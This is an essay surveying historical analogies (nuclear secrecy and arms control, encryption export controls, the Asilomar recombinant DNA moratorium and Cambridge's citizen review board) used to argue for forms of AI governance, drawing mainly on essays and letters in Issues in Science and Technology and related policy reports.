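# Historical Analogies for Governing AI in Issues in Science and Technology

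## The magazine, its essays and how an argument from history works

A historical analogy is an argument that a lesson from a past case applies to a present one because the two share a relevant feature. Such arguments are common in debates about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs. Others have asked for a halt to some AI research, much as biologists halted certain genetic experiments in the 1970s. Vermeer (2024) observes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND, that people already use what they think AI is like to justify one form of governance over another.

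*Issues in Science and Technology*, a US policy magazine, has for decades published essays on nuclear weapons, biotechnology and advice to Congress. More recently, it has also published essays on the lessons of such cases for AI.

### The magazine and its Forum

The National Academy of Sciences and Arizona State University publish the magazine four times a year. Frank Press, then the Academy's president, started it in 1984. In *40 Years of Issues*, the editors describe its purpose as "reasoned discussion, and informed debate" of questions in which science matters. Exact Editions' digital archive, *Issues in Science & Technology*, lists 168 issues up to Fall 2026. The Fall 2026 issue is about AI and public policy. In it, an anthropologist argues that regulators who want the public to trust AI in science can learn from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

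In *About Us*, the editors place *Issues in Science and Technology* between popular magazines, where journalists report on experts, and professional journals, where experts address each other. In it, researchers, officials and business leaders write for a broad audience. According to *Editorial Information*, anyone may submit an informed, policy-relevant article, and a feature runs to 4,000 or 5,000 words. The editors accept all responsible points of view and attribute the opinions to the authors alone, so the magazine has no position of its own on AI.

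Readers' replies to the essays appear in the *Forum*, grouped by essay. As of 2024, the editors print some of the letters and put all of them online. In the Summer 2024 issue, Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy in Munich, surveyed the world's emerging AI rules in *Governing AI With Intelligence*. The Fall issue carried three replies under the title *Second-Order Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. A computer scientist wanted policymakers to consider job losses and energy use as well. Martha Minow, a law professor at Harvard, asked how workers' groups, Indigenous groups and charities could join the decisions about design and data that companies now make. The third writer doubted Gasser's premise and thought the variety of national strategies looked more like a failure to agree than like norms taking shape.

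Of the magazine's AI essays, Aidinoff and Kaiser's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (2024) argues most directly from history. Emmanuel Didier wrote about oversight of AI companies for the collection *An AI Society* (2024). Several older essays concern other technologies. Preston's *Ethics, Experts, and the Public in the Synthetic Age* (2020) is about gene editing. The *Forum* published a reply to Thomas Schelling on nuclear deterrence (Winter 2007), replies to Henry Miller and Gregory Conko on biotechnology rules (Winter 2001), and replies to Chubin (Spring 2001) on the closing of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

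| Essay by | Date | Subject | About AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidinoff and Kaiser | May 21, 2024 | Nuclear weapons, biotechnology and forensic science as precedents for AI | Yes |
| Gasser | Summer 2024 | Emerging rules for AI around the world | Yes |
| Didier | Winter 2024 | Oversight of companies that build generative AI | Yes |
| Preston | Spring 2020 | Experts, the public and gene editing | No |
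| Schelling | Fall 2006; reply Winter 2007 | Nuclear deterrence | No |
| Miller and Conko | Fall 2000; replies Winter 2001 | Regulation of biotechnology | No |
| Chubin | Replies Spring 2001 | Advice to Congress after the Office of Technology Assessment | No |

The Aidinoff and Kaiser essay is safer to cite by its date, May 21, 2024, than by issue. The magazine's listing, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, gives that date but no issue for the essay, although it places two companion essays under Summer 2024.

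### The essay's origin and its three principles

The essay began as a background paper commissioned for a discussion of AI and science. Jamieson, Mazza and Kearney recount in *Overview and Context* that the National Academy of Sciences and two Annenberg institutions invited just over two dozen experts to meet online in November 2023 and at Sunnylands, an estate in California, in February 2024. The organizers asked for several background papers, including one on how society had handled earlier transformative technologies. Marc Aidinoff, a historian of technology, and David Kaiser, a historian of science and physicist at MIT, wrote that paper. The magazine published condensed and edited versions in *Strategies to Govern AI Effectively*, and the full text followed in November 2024 as a chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*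 (2024).

The Academy co-organized the meetings and co-publishes the magazine. William Kearney is an editor of both the book and the magazine, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *New Book Explores Promise and Perils of AI for Scientific Community*. Gasser and Minow, the author and the letter-writer, were both at Sunnylands. This small circle did not impose a single view. Aidinoff and Kaiser are skeptical of scientists governing themselves, but Jamieson and colleagues write in the same book that the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists proposed safety rules for gene splicing, "confirmed the importance of transparency and self-regulation among scientists."

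Self-regulation means rules that the developers of a technology set and enforce for themselves; Aidinoff and Kaiser call it "self-policing." A voluntary moratorium, one form of it, is an agreed halt to research or publication that no law compels. Their thesis is that people make technologies and can therefore govern them, and that for AI this requires continuing democratic oversight, in which technical experts are one voice among several. Aidinoff and Kaiser draw three principles from their cases:

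1. Self-policing is not enough. Voluntary moratoria have rarely if ever sufficed, especially once a technology leaves the laboratory. The reason they give is a limit on expertise: scientists can foresee technical hazards better than they can foresee what officials, police forces or newspapers will do with an invention, so they cannot know where all the boundaries should lie.
2. Oversight must extend beyond the research community. Long negotiation between researchers and nonspecialists can build trust and produce clear rules, under which universities and companies can then work.
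3. Reviews must recur. Specialists and laypeople should regularly re-examine both the technology and the ways people use it, and civic organizations with a record of defending rights should have real power in the process.

The third principle resembles technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform decisions about it. An assessment can be a single report, whereas Aidinoff and Kaiser want the work repeated.

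In the longer chapter, *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators fix on a single episode, usually the Manhattan Project (the wartime program that built the atomic bomb) or Asilomar. They use three cases, each of which brings out a different scale of harm. Nuclear weapons raised questions about national and global security, gene splicing about the health of the neighborhood around a laboratory, and the polygraph, or lie detector, about individuals' civil rights. AI may raise questions at all three scales. They write that no case matches AI perfectly, and that even the mismatches can clarify the options.

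The three cases do not support the three principles equally. In the nuclear case, control passed from the scientists to the government early on, but Aidinoff and Kaiser treat the secrecy that followed as a warning about official abuse. Oversight from outside the laboratory was not sufficient, so the case supports the narrower claim that oversight must be both external and open to critics. The phrase "rarely, if ever" is also a claim about how often moratoria fail, which three chosen cases cannot establish.

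Didier (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without using a precedent. *The Question Isn't Asset or Threat; It's Oversight* starts from a joint interview in *Le Monde* with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks and disagree about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Bengio thinks it is revolutionary and therefore dangerous. Didier links this view to the philosopher Hans Jonas's case for precaution, and from there to ethical guidelines. LeCun, then at Meta, thinks the technology is a few years old and its dangers are manageable, largely with more AI. Didier asks who decides what counts as a better decision, and draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter to answer that in a democracy law and government do. Didier concludes that both views lead to oversight of the corporations. But LeCun's remedy in this account is technical, something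 like a spam filter for fakes, and Didier supplies the step from there to regulation.

### The steps of a historical analogy

An argument from history has a past case, a feature that the case supposedly shares with AI, a lesson, and differences between the case and AI that could invalidate the lesson. Advocates tend to supply the case and the lesson and leave the reader to work out the rest. Some people have tried to be more methodical. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a June 2024 workshop in Washington that combined history with backcasting, in which planners imagine a future and work backward to find the steps that would lead to it.

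Vermeer's history of encryption makes a good worked example. Until the 1970s the US government was almost the only user of strong encryption. Then academics with federal funding invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for ordinary commerce. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the funding. It then turned to arms-export rules, telling an engineering society that a symposium on cryptography would violate them. After Congress held hearings, the agency changed course in 1979 and began to talk with academics, and the two sides reached a consensus on limited security review. Over the following two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones, while banks and online shops came to depend on them, and the consensus broke down. A National Academies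 report concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and within a few years most of the export restrictions were gone.

Encryption resembles AI in that the end product is not physical. Encryption consists of algorithms and software, and an AI model consists of code and weights, the numbers that training produces. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends on controlling the distribution of such products. Despite export controls, determined users got strong encryption, American firms lost sales abroad, and the weak "export-grade" versions left security holes that still mattered in 2023.

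Vermeer thinks one difference is that the spread of encryption probably posed smaller security risks than those people fear from AI. He also judges that the controls very likely did limit the global spread of strong encryption. So a government that feared something much worse than unreadable messages might accept the lost sales in exchange for a delay. Hardware may be another difference. If dangerous AI requires specialized chips, a government can control them, but Vermeer warns that this option may disappear if general-purpose computers are enough.

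Whether AI shares a feature with a past case can change while a law is still being drafted. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article that draws lessons from the industrial revolution, discusses S.B. 1047, a 2024 California AI bill that used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Better training methods could allow a dangerous model to be trained with fewer operations than that. An early draft also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as one above the threshold, but political pressure led to the clause's removal by that summer.

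### Which features to compare

Vermeer compares four precedents on the features that he considers most relevant to governance:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use (civilian and military) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, at the time of Asilomar |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
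| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries are judgments, and some are debatable. Vermeer says the internet and encryption both run on hardware and have end products that are not physical, yet he marks the internet as having controllable assets and encryption as having none. Anyone who adds a column for AI will also have to decide whether it has controllable assets.

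Vermeer leaves that column blank and sets out three scenarios. If AI poses serious risks, costs a great deal to build and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor, an international structure like the nuclear one may suit it. If the risks are minimal, the internet is the better guide. The US government paid for the early research, then handed the network's infrastructure to private owners in 1995 and left technical standards to engineers who worked by consensus. This left the government with less control, and the engineers refused its request for protocol changes to ease lawful access to communications. If the risks are serious but the barriers to entry are low, Vermeer prefers the genetic engineering model, in which trusted bodies help researchers agree on norms, and cautions against repeating the encryption controls. Different AI systems could fall under different scenarios,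 provided their development can be kept separate.

Across all four histories, he finds that governance worked best where the parties sustained a consensus on norms, that physical assets were far easier to control than knowledge or software, and that government and industry had to work together. He therefore thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. As evidence, he cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, which even many of its signatories ignored. He makes only modest claims for the lessons of history, quoting the scholar Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half."

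An author's choice of years and places can determine the lesson before any comparison with AI begins. Aidinoff and Kaiser look at American nuclear secrecy in the 1940s and 1950s and find overreach. Vermeer looks at the treaties and inspections of later decades and finds a partial success, since only ten states have ever acquired the bomb. On gene splicing, Vermeer credits scientists' shared norms and the national bodies that formalized them, while Aidinoff and Kaiser continue past Asilomar to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents and officials negotiated their own rules.

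## Nuclear weapons: secrecy and arms control

Aidinoff and Kaiser's nuclear case begins with the discovery of fission in December 1938 and deals with secrecy, not arms control (agreements between states that limit the development, possession or use of weapons). A lesson about secrecy does not necessarily apply to arms control, since a government can classify far too much of its research and still sign a good treaty.

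### From Szilard's moratorium to "born secret"

Governments saw the military uses of fission within months of its discovery. By April 1939 the German education ministry was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military applications, and Japan had begun a study of fission weapons. That spring the émigré physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing new findings on fission while continuing their experiments. Physicists who wanted credit for their discoveries refused. Szilard then proposed that authors submit their papers as usual, to establish who had discovered what, and that editors hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe. The scheme was hard to run, but some journals adopted it.

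Aidinoff and Kaiser describe an effect of the moratorium that Szilard had not intended. It kept results from Soviet physicists but also alerted them that the results mattered. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist in Leningrad, had already told the Soviet government in 1939 that fission might have military uses. When he and his colleagues noticed fewer papers on fission in the *Physical Review*, an American journal, they took the decline as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility and pressed Moscow harder to act.

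In June 1942 the Manhattan Project absorbed the Allies' scattered study groups, and officials began to control materials and people as well as papers. The FBI and military intelligence checked researchers' backgrounds. General Leslie Groves, the commanding officer, imposed compartmentalization, which limited how much any one person knew about the project. After the war Congress wrote such practices into law in the Atomic Energy Act, which treated whole categories of nuclear information as "born secret," or classified by default until officials reviewed and released them. The act also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable materials, which effectively kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened the rules in 1954.

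Officials also used classification against their critics. The Federation of Atomic Scientists had some early success lobbying for civilian control of nuclear technology. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities then pursued its members with selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies. Officials often cited national security to keep the relevant files from the members' lawyers.

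Aidinoff and Kaiser draw from this a warning for AI about "bureaucratic overreach and political abuse." They accept that some nuclear secrets deserved protection, but they think the postwar system cut off legitimate research, held back responsible private investment and stifled political debate. They are responding to calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. Some people making these calls want a large coordinated effort, while others want tight control over information, and the warning applies mainly to the second group. It also depends on the assumption that the state keeps the secrets, whereas companies now hold many of AI's secrets. A company can refuse to publish its methods but cannot classify the evidence a critic needs for a defense. The abuses of the 1940s and 1950s would become more likely if a government took over AI research or classified it.

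### Secrecy and the arms race

Aidinoff and Kaiser also claim that "overzealous secrecy accelerated the arms race," though they qualify this with "arguably." They cite three pieces of evidence: the missing papers spurred on Soviet physicists, classification strained relations with Britain, and the Soviet Union built fission and fusion bombs within a few years of the war, with help from spies. The spying, if anything, counts against the claim, because spies helped the Soviet program by getting past the secrecy, and open publication of the same designs would presumably have helped it at least as much. The missing papers are better evidence, but Kurchatov had warned his government before he noticed them. They may have sped up the Soviet program, but nobody can say by how much, or how much open publication would have helped Germany's.

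A stronger argument for the claim concerns trust between governments. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholarship that compares the two technologies, including a study by Zaidi and Dafoe of why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe list excessive secrecy among the causes, along with Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty and domestic political maneuvering. If secrecy helped cause the plan's failure, it also contributed to the arms race. But Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, argue that the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. "Arguably" is therefore about as strong a word as the evidence allows.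 It is much clearer that secrecy failed to stop the bomb from spreading.

Two other works in Hatz's review deal with secrecy directly. Grace judges Szilard's efforts a limited or ambiguous success. They probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how their research could be used. Ord cites the Soviet spying to argue that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, and that rivals would stay close behind. Developers should therefore not delay safety work in the hope that a secret lead will give them time for it later. This lesson carries over to AI more easily than Aidinoff and Kaiser's because it depends only on ideas leaking.

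### Arms control in the magazine

In *Governance of the Inconceivable* (Spring 2022), the magazine's editor, Margonelli, recalls that the Winter 1985 issue had seven experts on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, and an essay by Senator John Glenn on nonproliferation agreements he was helping to negotiate. The subject faded after the Cold War. When Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert in February 2022, the magazine's most recent article on nuclear weapons was from 2010. In it, the political scientist John Mueller argued that exaggerated fear of the weapons had led to poor policy.

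Margonelli credits governance for the quiet decades. The weapons grew more sophisticated, but Americans came to trust the official and unofficial arrangements that seemed to prevent catastrophe. She concludes that governance has to create trust as well as prevent disasters. Her own account suggests another explanation, that the Soviet Union had collapsed and people stopped thinking about the weapons.

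The magazine had discussed arms control for AI five years earlier. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni (2017) opposed regulating AI as a whole. They argued that AI is not one thing, that people in many countries already work on it, and that restrictions would hold back uses such as cancer detection and safer aircraft. They considered the danger of superhuman machines too speculative to justify controls at that time. They did support a pause on autonomous weapons, which select targets and fire on their own, until nations agreed on limits.

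Their precedent was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they call a major reason that South Africa, Brazil and Argentina dropped their weapons programs. The chronology makes these weak examples, since all three countries joined the treaty in the 1990s, after they had given up their programs. The Etzionis themselves point out another difficulty. Existing treaties cover things with fairly clear boundaries, while nearly all weapons software has some autonomy. They distinguish three levels:

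- With a human in the loop, a person chooses the target and orders the use of force. Their example is Israel's Iron Dome missile defense.
- With a human on the loop, the machine can choose and fire, but a person can override it. Their example is a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea.
- A fully autonomous weapon operates without any human input. They suggest that nations try to ban at least this kind.

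A scholar at the Hastings Center and Yale replied in the Forum that fall with *Eyes on AI* (2017). The reply faults the Etzionis for ignoring international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, and for choosing two defensive systems as examples when the proposed bans do not focus on such systems. According to the reply, the central debate is about what "meaningful human control" a military must keep when it delegates killing to machines, even with a person in or on the loop. This is a serious problem for the three levels, because an operator with two seconds to veto a machine's choice is on the loop but controls very little.

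The magazine returned to the subject in 2022 with *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had spent years campaigning for a ban. Russell reports that 30 countries supported a treaty, and that the United States and Russia had together prevented any discussion of a binding one. He thinks campaigners were wrong to concentrate on accidental attacks on civilians, and he appeals instead to national self-interest. Small armed drones that need no operator would be cheap, and an attacker could launch a million at once, so they would become weapons of mass destruction. Russell believes the United States has accepted this argument before. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 because he had become convinced they would reduce American security.

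Russell also discusses a compromise based on the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. A minimum size for autonomous weapons would ban swarms of small drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. He calls this better than nothing, though it would still allow machines to decide whom to kill.

Two readers reply in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* (2022). A former UN disarmament chief notes that the expert group in Geneva works by consensus, so every state has a veto. The political scientist Robert Trager disputes Russell's biological weapons precedent. He argues that the major powers gave up biological weapons because they had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purpose. Soviet cheating did not make the other signatories much less secure. Autonomous weapons may have no such substitute,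 so he expects the major powers to keep them. He would first try to stop advanced versions from spreading, as states did with nuclear weapons, while also building norms against their use.

### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and began work in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civil plants in states without nuclear weapons to check that nobody diverts material to a military program. Besides Altman, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have cited it as a model for governing AI. An AI version could set standards, promote safe uses, conduct technical research, inspect developers and help rival states cooperate. The IAEA's record is part of its appeal. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work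 for AI*, oppose copying it but call its inspections extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. They add that the agency helped reverse most violations it found, though not North Korea's.

Their objection is that nuclear inspections work because a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect minute traces of these materials. AI is mostly software, and people use it for almost everything. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so an agreement can allow the reactor and forbid enrichment to that level and plutonium extraction. No such step separates good uses of AI from bad ones, because the system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

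Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, doubts that the nuclear line was ever so firm. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most proliferation crises arose from disagreement about where the line was, and that states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. She also thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. Her history weakens the claim that AI cannot have an agency because it has no natural line. But it does not identify a line for AI, whereas nuclear negotiators could debate enrichment levels.

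The objection that AI models can be copied is harder to answer. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can download it. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove its safety features by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). By contrast, a state that transfers reactors and centrifuges has to move large objects that other states can notice.

AI also differs from early nuclear technology in who builds it. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. But the U.S. government dominated early nuclear technology partly because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a monopoly. Congress could in principle do the same for AI, but it would have to take over an enormous existing industry, whereas in 1946 it only had to prevent one from forming.

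AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI inspectorate would have no obvious point at which to raise the alarm. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to ask whether a state has one. The value of AI, however, rises gradually with performance, and a state slightly behind the leaders gets most of the benefit. The commentary prefers bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would limit conduct instead, and suggest that states notify each other of large training runs, much as the American and Soviet navies agreed to give notice of dangerous maneuvers.

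### Chips in place of uranium

Supporters of the nuclear model reply that AI does have a scarce physical ingredient, specialized chips. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Klyman and Piliero accept this as the one helpful similarity. According to Hatz's review, Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms agreements, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. Sastry and colleagues also favor controls on hardware but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that a leak of a trained model has no nuclear parallel.

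A US rule of November 2026 is a current test. Earlier controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says the new rule is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster sets out the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips that they know will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule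 also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips might be sent on from there to China.

Such a rule is needed because chips, unlike uranium, can be used over the internet. A company in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Malaysia. To enforce the rule, officials have to know where the chips are, who a data center's customers are, and who owns those customers. The same rule removed an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. So the US government has dropped a control on the software, which is easy to copy, and tightened its controls on the hardware.

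The evidence that chips are traceable is mixed. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite the controls. The firm also estimates that customers or providers have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the new rule. The first estimate suggests that many chips escaped the earlier controls, and the second that legal businesses respond to the new one. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a *New York Times* report on a market in Shenzhen where vendors described sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized places. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining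 chip* (2026) objects that smuggling is only part of the problem, because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware.

Scarcity may not last either. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and concludes that technology controls are likely to weaken over time. After the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from American technology in 2019, Huawei adapted and arguably became stronger. As with encryption, controls could still be worthwhile for the delay they cause.

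Even if the chip rule worked perfectly, the case for an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would be incomplete. The IAEA inspects states that have agreed to inspection, while the chip rule is one country's restriction on a rival. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see an arrangement as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Chip controls could give an international agency something to inspect, but they could also make China less willing to join it.

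### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

Hatz studied how scholars use the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works by the problem they address.

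| Problem | Nuclear material | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Szilard, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | Do not rely on secrecy; consider international control |
| International security | Deterrence, Atoms for Peace | Deter a bid for dominance by threatening AI infrastructure; share benefits and restrict chips |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT, arms control treaties | An inspection agency; limits on specific military uses |
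| Domestic safety regulation | Rules for nuclear power plants | Developers must show that risks stay below a set level; accident reporting and liability |

The domestic group is the most optimistic. It is based on the regulation of power plants, which has little to do with bombs, so objections about arms races and proliferation mostly don't apply to it.

Hatz's main finding is that an imperfect analogy can still be useful in three ways. First, it can supply concepts, such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", which adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under this concept, each power holds back from seeking AI dominance because rivals could attack its critical systems. Second, an analogy can help people avoid a policy that failed, or one that worked for nuclear weapons but would not work for AI. Third, it can make ambitious ideas respectable. Statesmen in 1946 seriously discussed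 an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, so people can at least discuss one for AI computing.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's account of secrecy is a warning of this sort. It depends on governments facing similar temptations to hide their mistakes and silence critics, not on AI resembling a bomb. The Baruch Plan appears in Hatz's review both as a warning and as an inspiration, so a policymaker cannot tell from the history alone which to take from it. Hatz chose works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, and their authors presumably thought the comparison worth making, so her review can show how they use it but not whether they would have learned more from aviation or medicine.

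## The Asilomar conference and the regulation of biotechnology

Szilard's moratorium covered only publication, but in 1974 molecular biologists asked one another to stop some experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not tried such self-policing since 1939. The experiments involved recombinant DNA (rDNA), which biologists make by joining genetic material from different sources.

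### From the moratorium letter to the federal guidelines

By then biologists could cut DNA with enzymes that leave the ends ready to join to other pieces. They could insert a fragment into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and so copy frog or fruit fly genes inside a bacterium. They usually used *E. coli*, which caused worry because strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A new piece of DNA might spread among people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects.

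Scientists at a 1973 research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. The Academy's committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, replied in July 1974 with an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The letter asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research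 would suffer.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. It did not restrict their work much, because it covered a small part of the field and the meeting to reconsider it was seven months away.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 140 scientists attended, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. Berg recalled that the scientists readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*. One participant warned that if they did nothing, the public would turn against them and legislators would step in. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now saw no danger and objected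 that nobody could measure the risks.

The conference decided that most of the work should resume under safeguards. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg and his fellow organizers wrote that containment should match the estimated risk, and they described four levels of physical containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, and the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. They placed more trust in biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments would still have to wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those with toxin genes, and batches of more than ten liters that could make harmful products. The organizers called all of these classifications provisional and proposed annual meetings to revise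 them.

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the researchers it funded, based on these recommendations. Biologists had written most of the rules, but a government agency could now make following them a condition of funding, so this was no longer self-regulation in the strict sense.

### The Cambridge board

Harvard was planning a special laboratory for rDNA work, and a local weekly had published an exposé about it. On June 23, the evening of the NIH announcement, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, convened a public hearing. After a second hearing on July 7, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest containment levels, P3 and P4, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

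The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would compete to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the hazards and he doubted he could find experts who had not already taken sides. He instead appointed residents, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a former mayor and a physician who specialized in infectious diseases. According to Cambridge Day, none of the appointees had done biological research.

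The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports. It met in public twice a week through the autumn, questioned scientists from both universities and held debates between advocates of rival safety rules. In December it recommended that the research go ahead with extra precautions. On February 7, 1977, the mayor's amendment for a complete ban failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and the council passed the ordinance 9–0. According to The Economist's *One city's concern*, the universities faced a seven-month delay.

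The city's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) began by requiring every rDNA experiment in Cambridge to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever was paying for it. It then added rules of its own:

- Institutions had to write a safety manual for the city to review, and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's safety committee was to include a technician and a community representative with no ties to the institution.
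- Any experiment in a P3 laboratory had to use an "EK2" host, a strain of *E. coli* that had been weakened so that it would rarely survive outside.
- Institutions had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect them in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review all proposals and visit laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

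The council banned experiments that required stricter containment than P3 with an EK2 host. If the NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment, the city's committee still had to approve the change. The committee still exists as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee.

### What the scientists and the citizens achieved

Berg and Singer (1995), two of the Asilomar organizers, declared the effort a success in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. They write that scientists had by then done millions of experiments and that nobody had linked the technology to any harm to public health. Congress had passed no restrictive law. Officials had started with strict guidelines and relaxed them as evidence came in, until most rDNA experiments needed no regulation. Berg and Singer recommend the same approach for other uncertain hazards.

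The safety record is weaker evidence for self-regulation than it appears. Berg and Singer also say that the scientists who thought rDNA harmless turned out to be right. If so, lax rules would probably have produced the same record. The history better supports their advice to start with strict rules and loosen them later, because that approach let research continue while biologists learned whether their fears were justified.

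Berg and Singer do not mention Cambridge, which Aidinoff and Kaiser treat as the most important part of the story. They see the biologists' self-policing as a small part of a long negotiation with people outside science. They point out that citizens' groups in six other places, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, also worked out local rules instead of simply adopting the federal ones. They believe the process built the trust that helped Cambridge become a center of the biotechnology industry.

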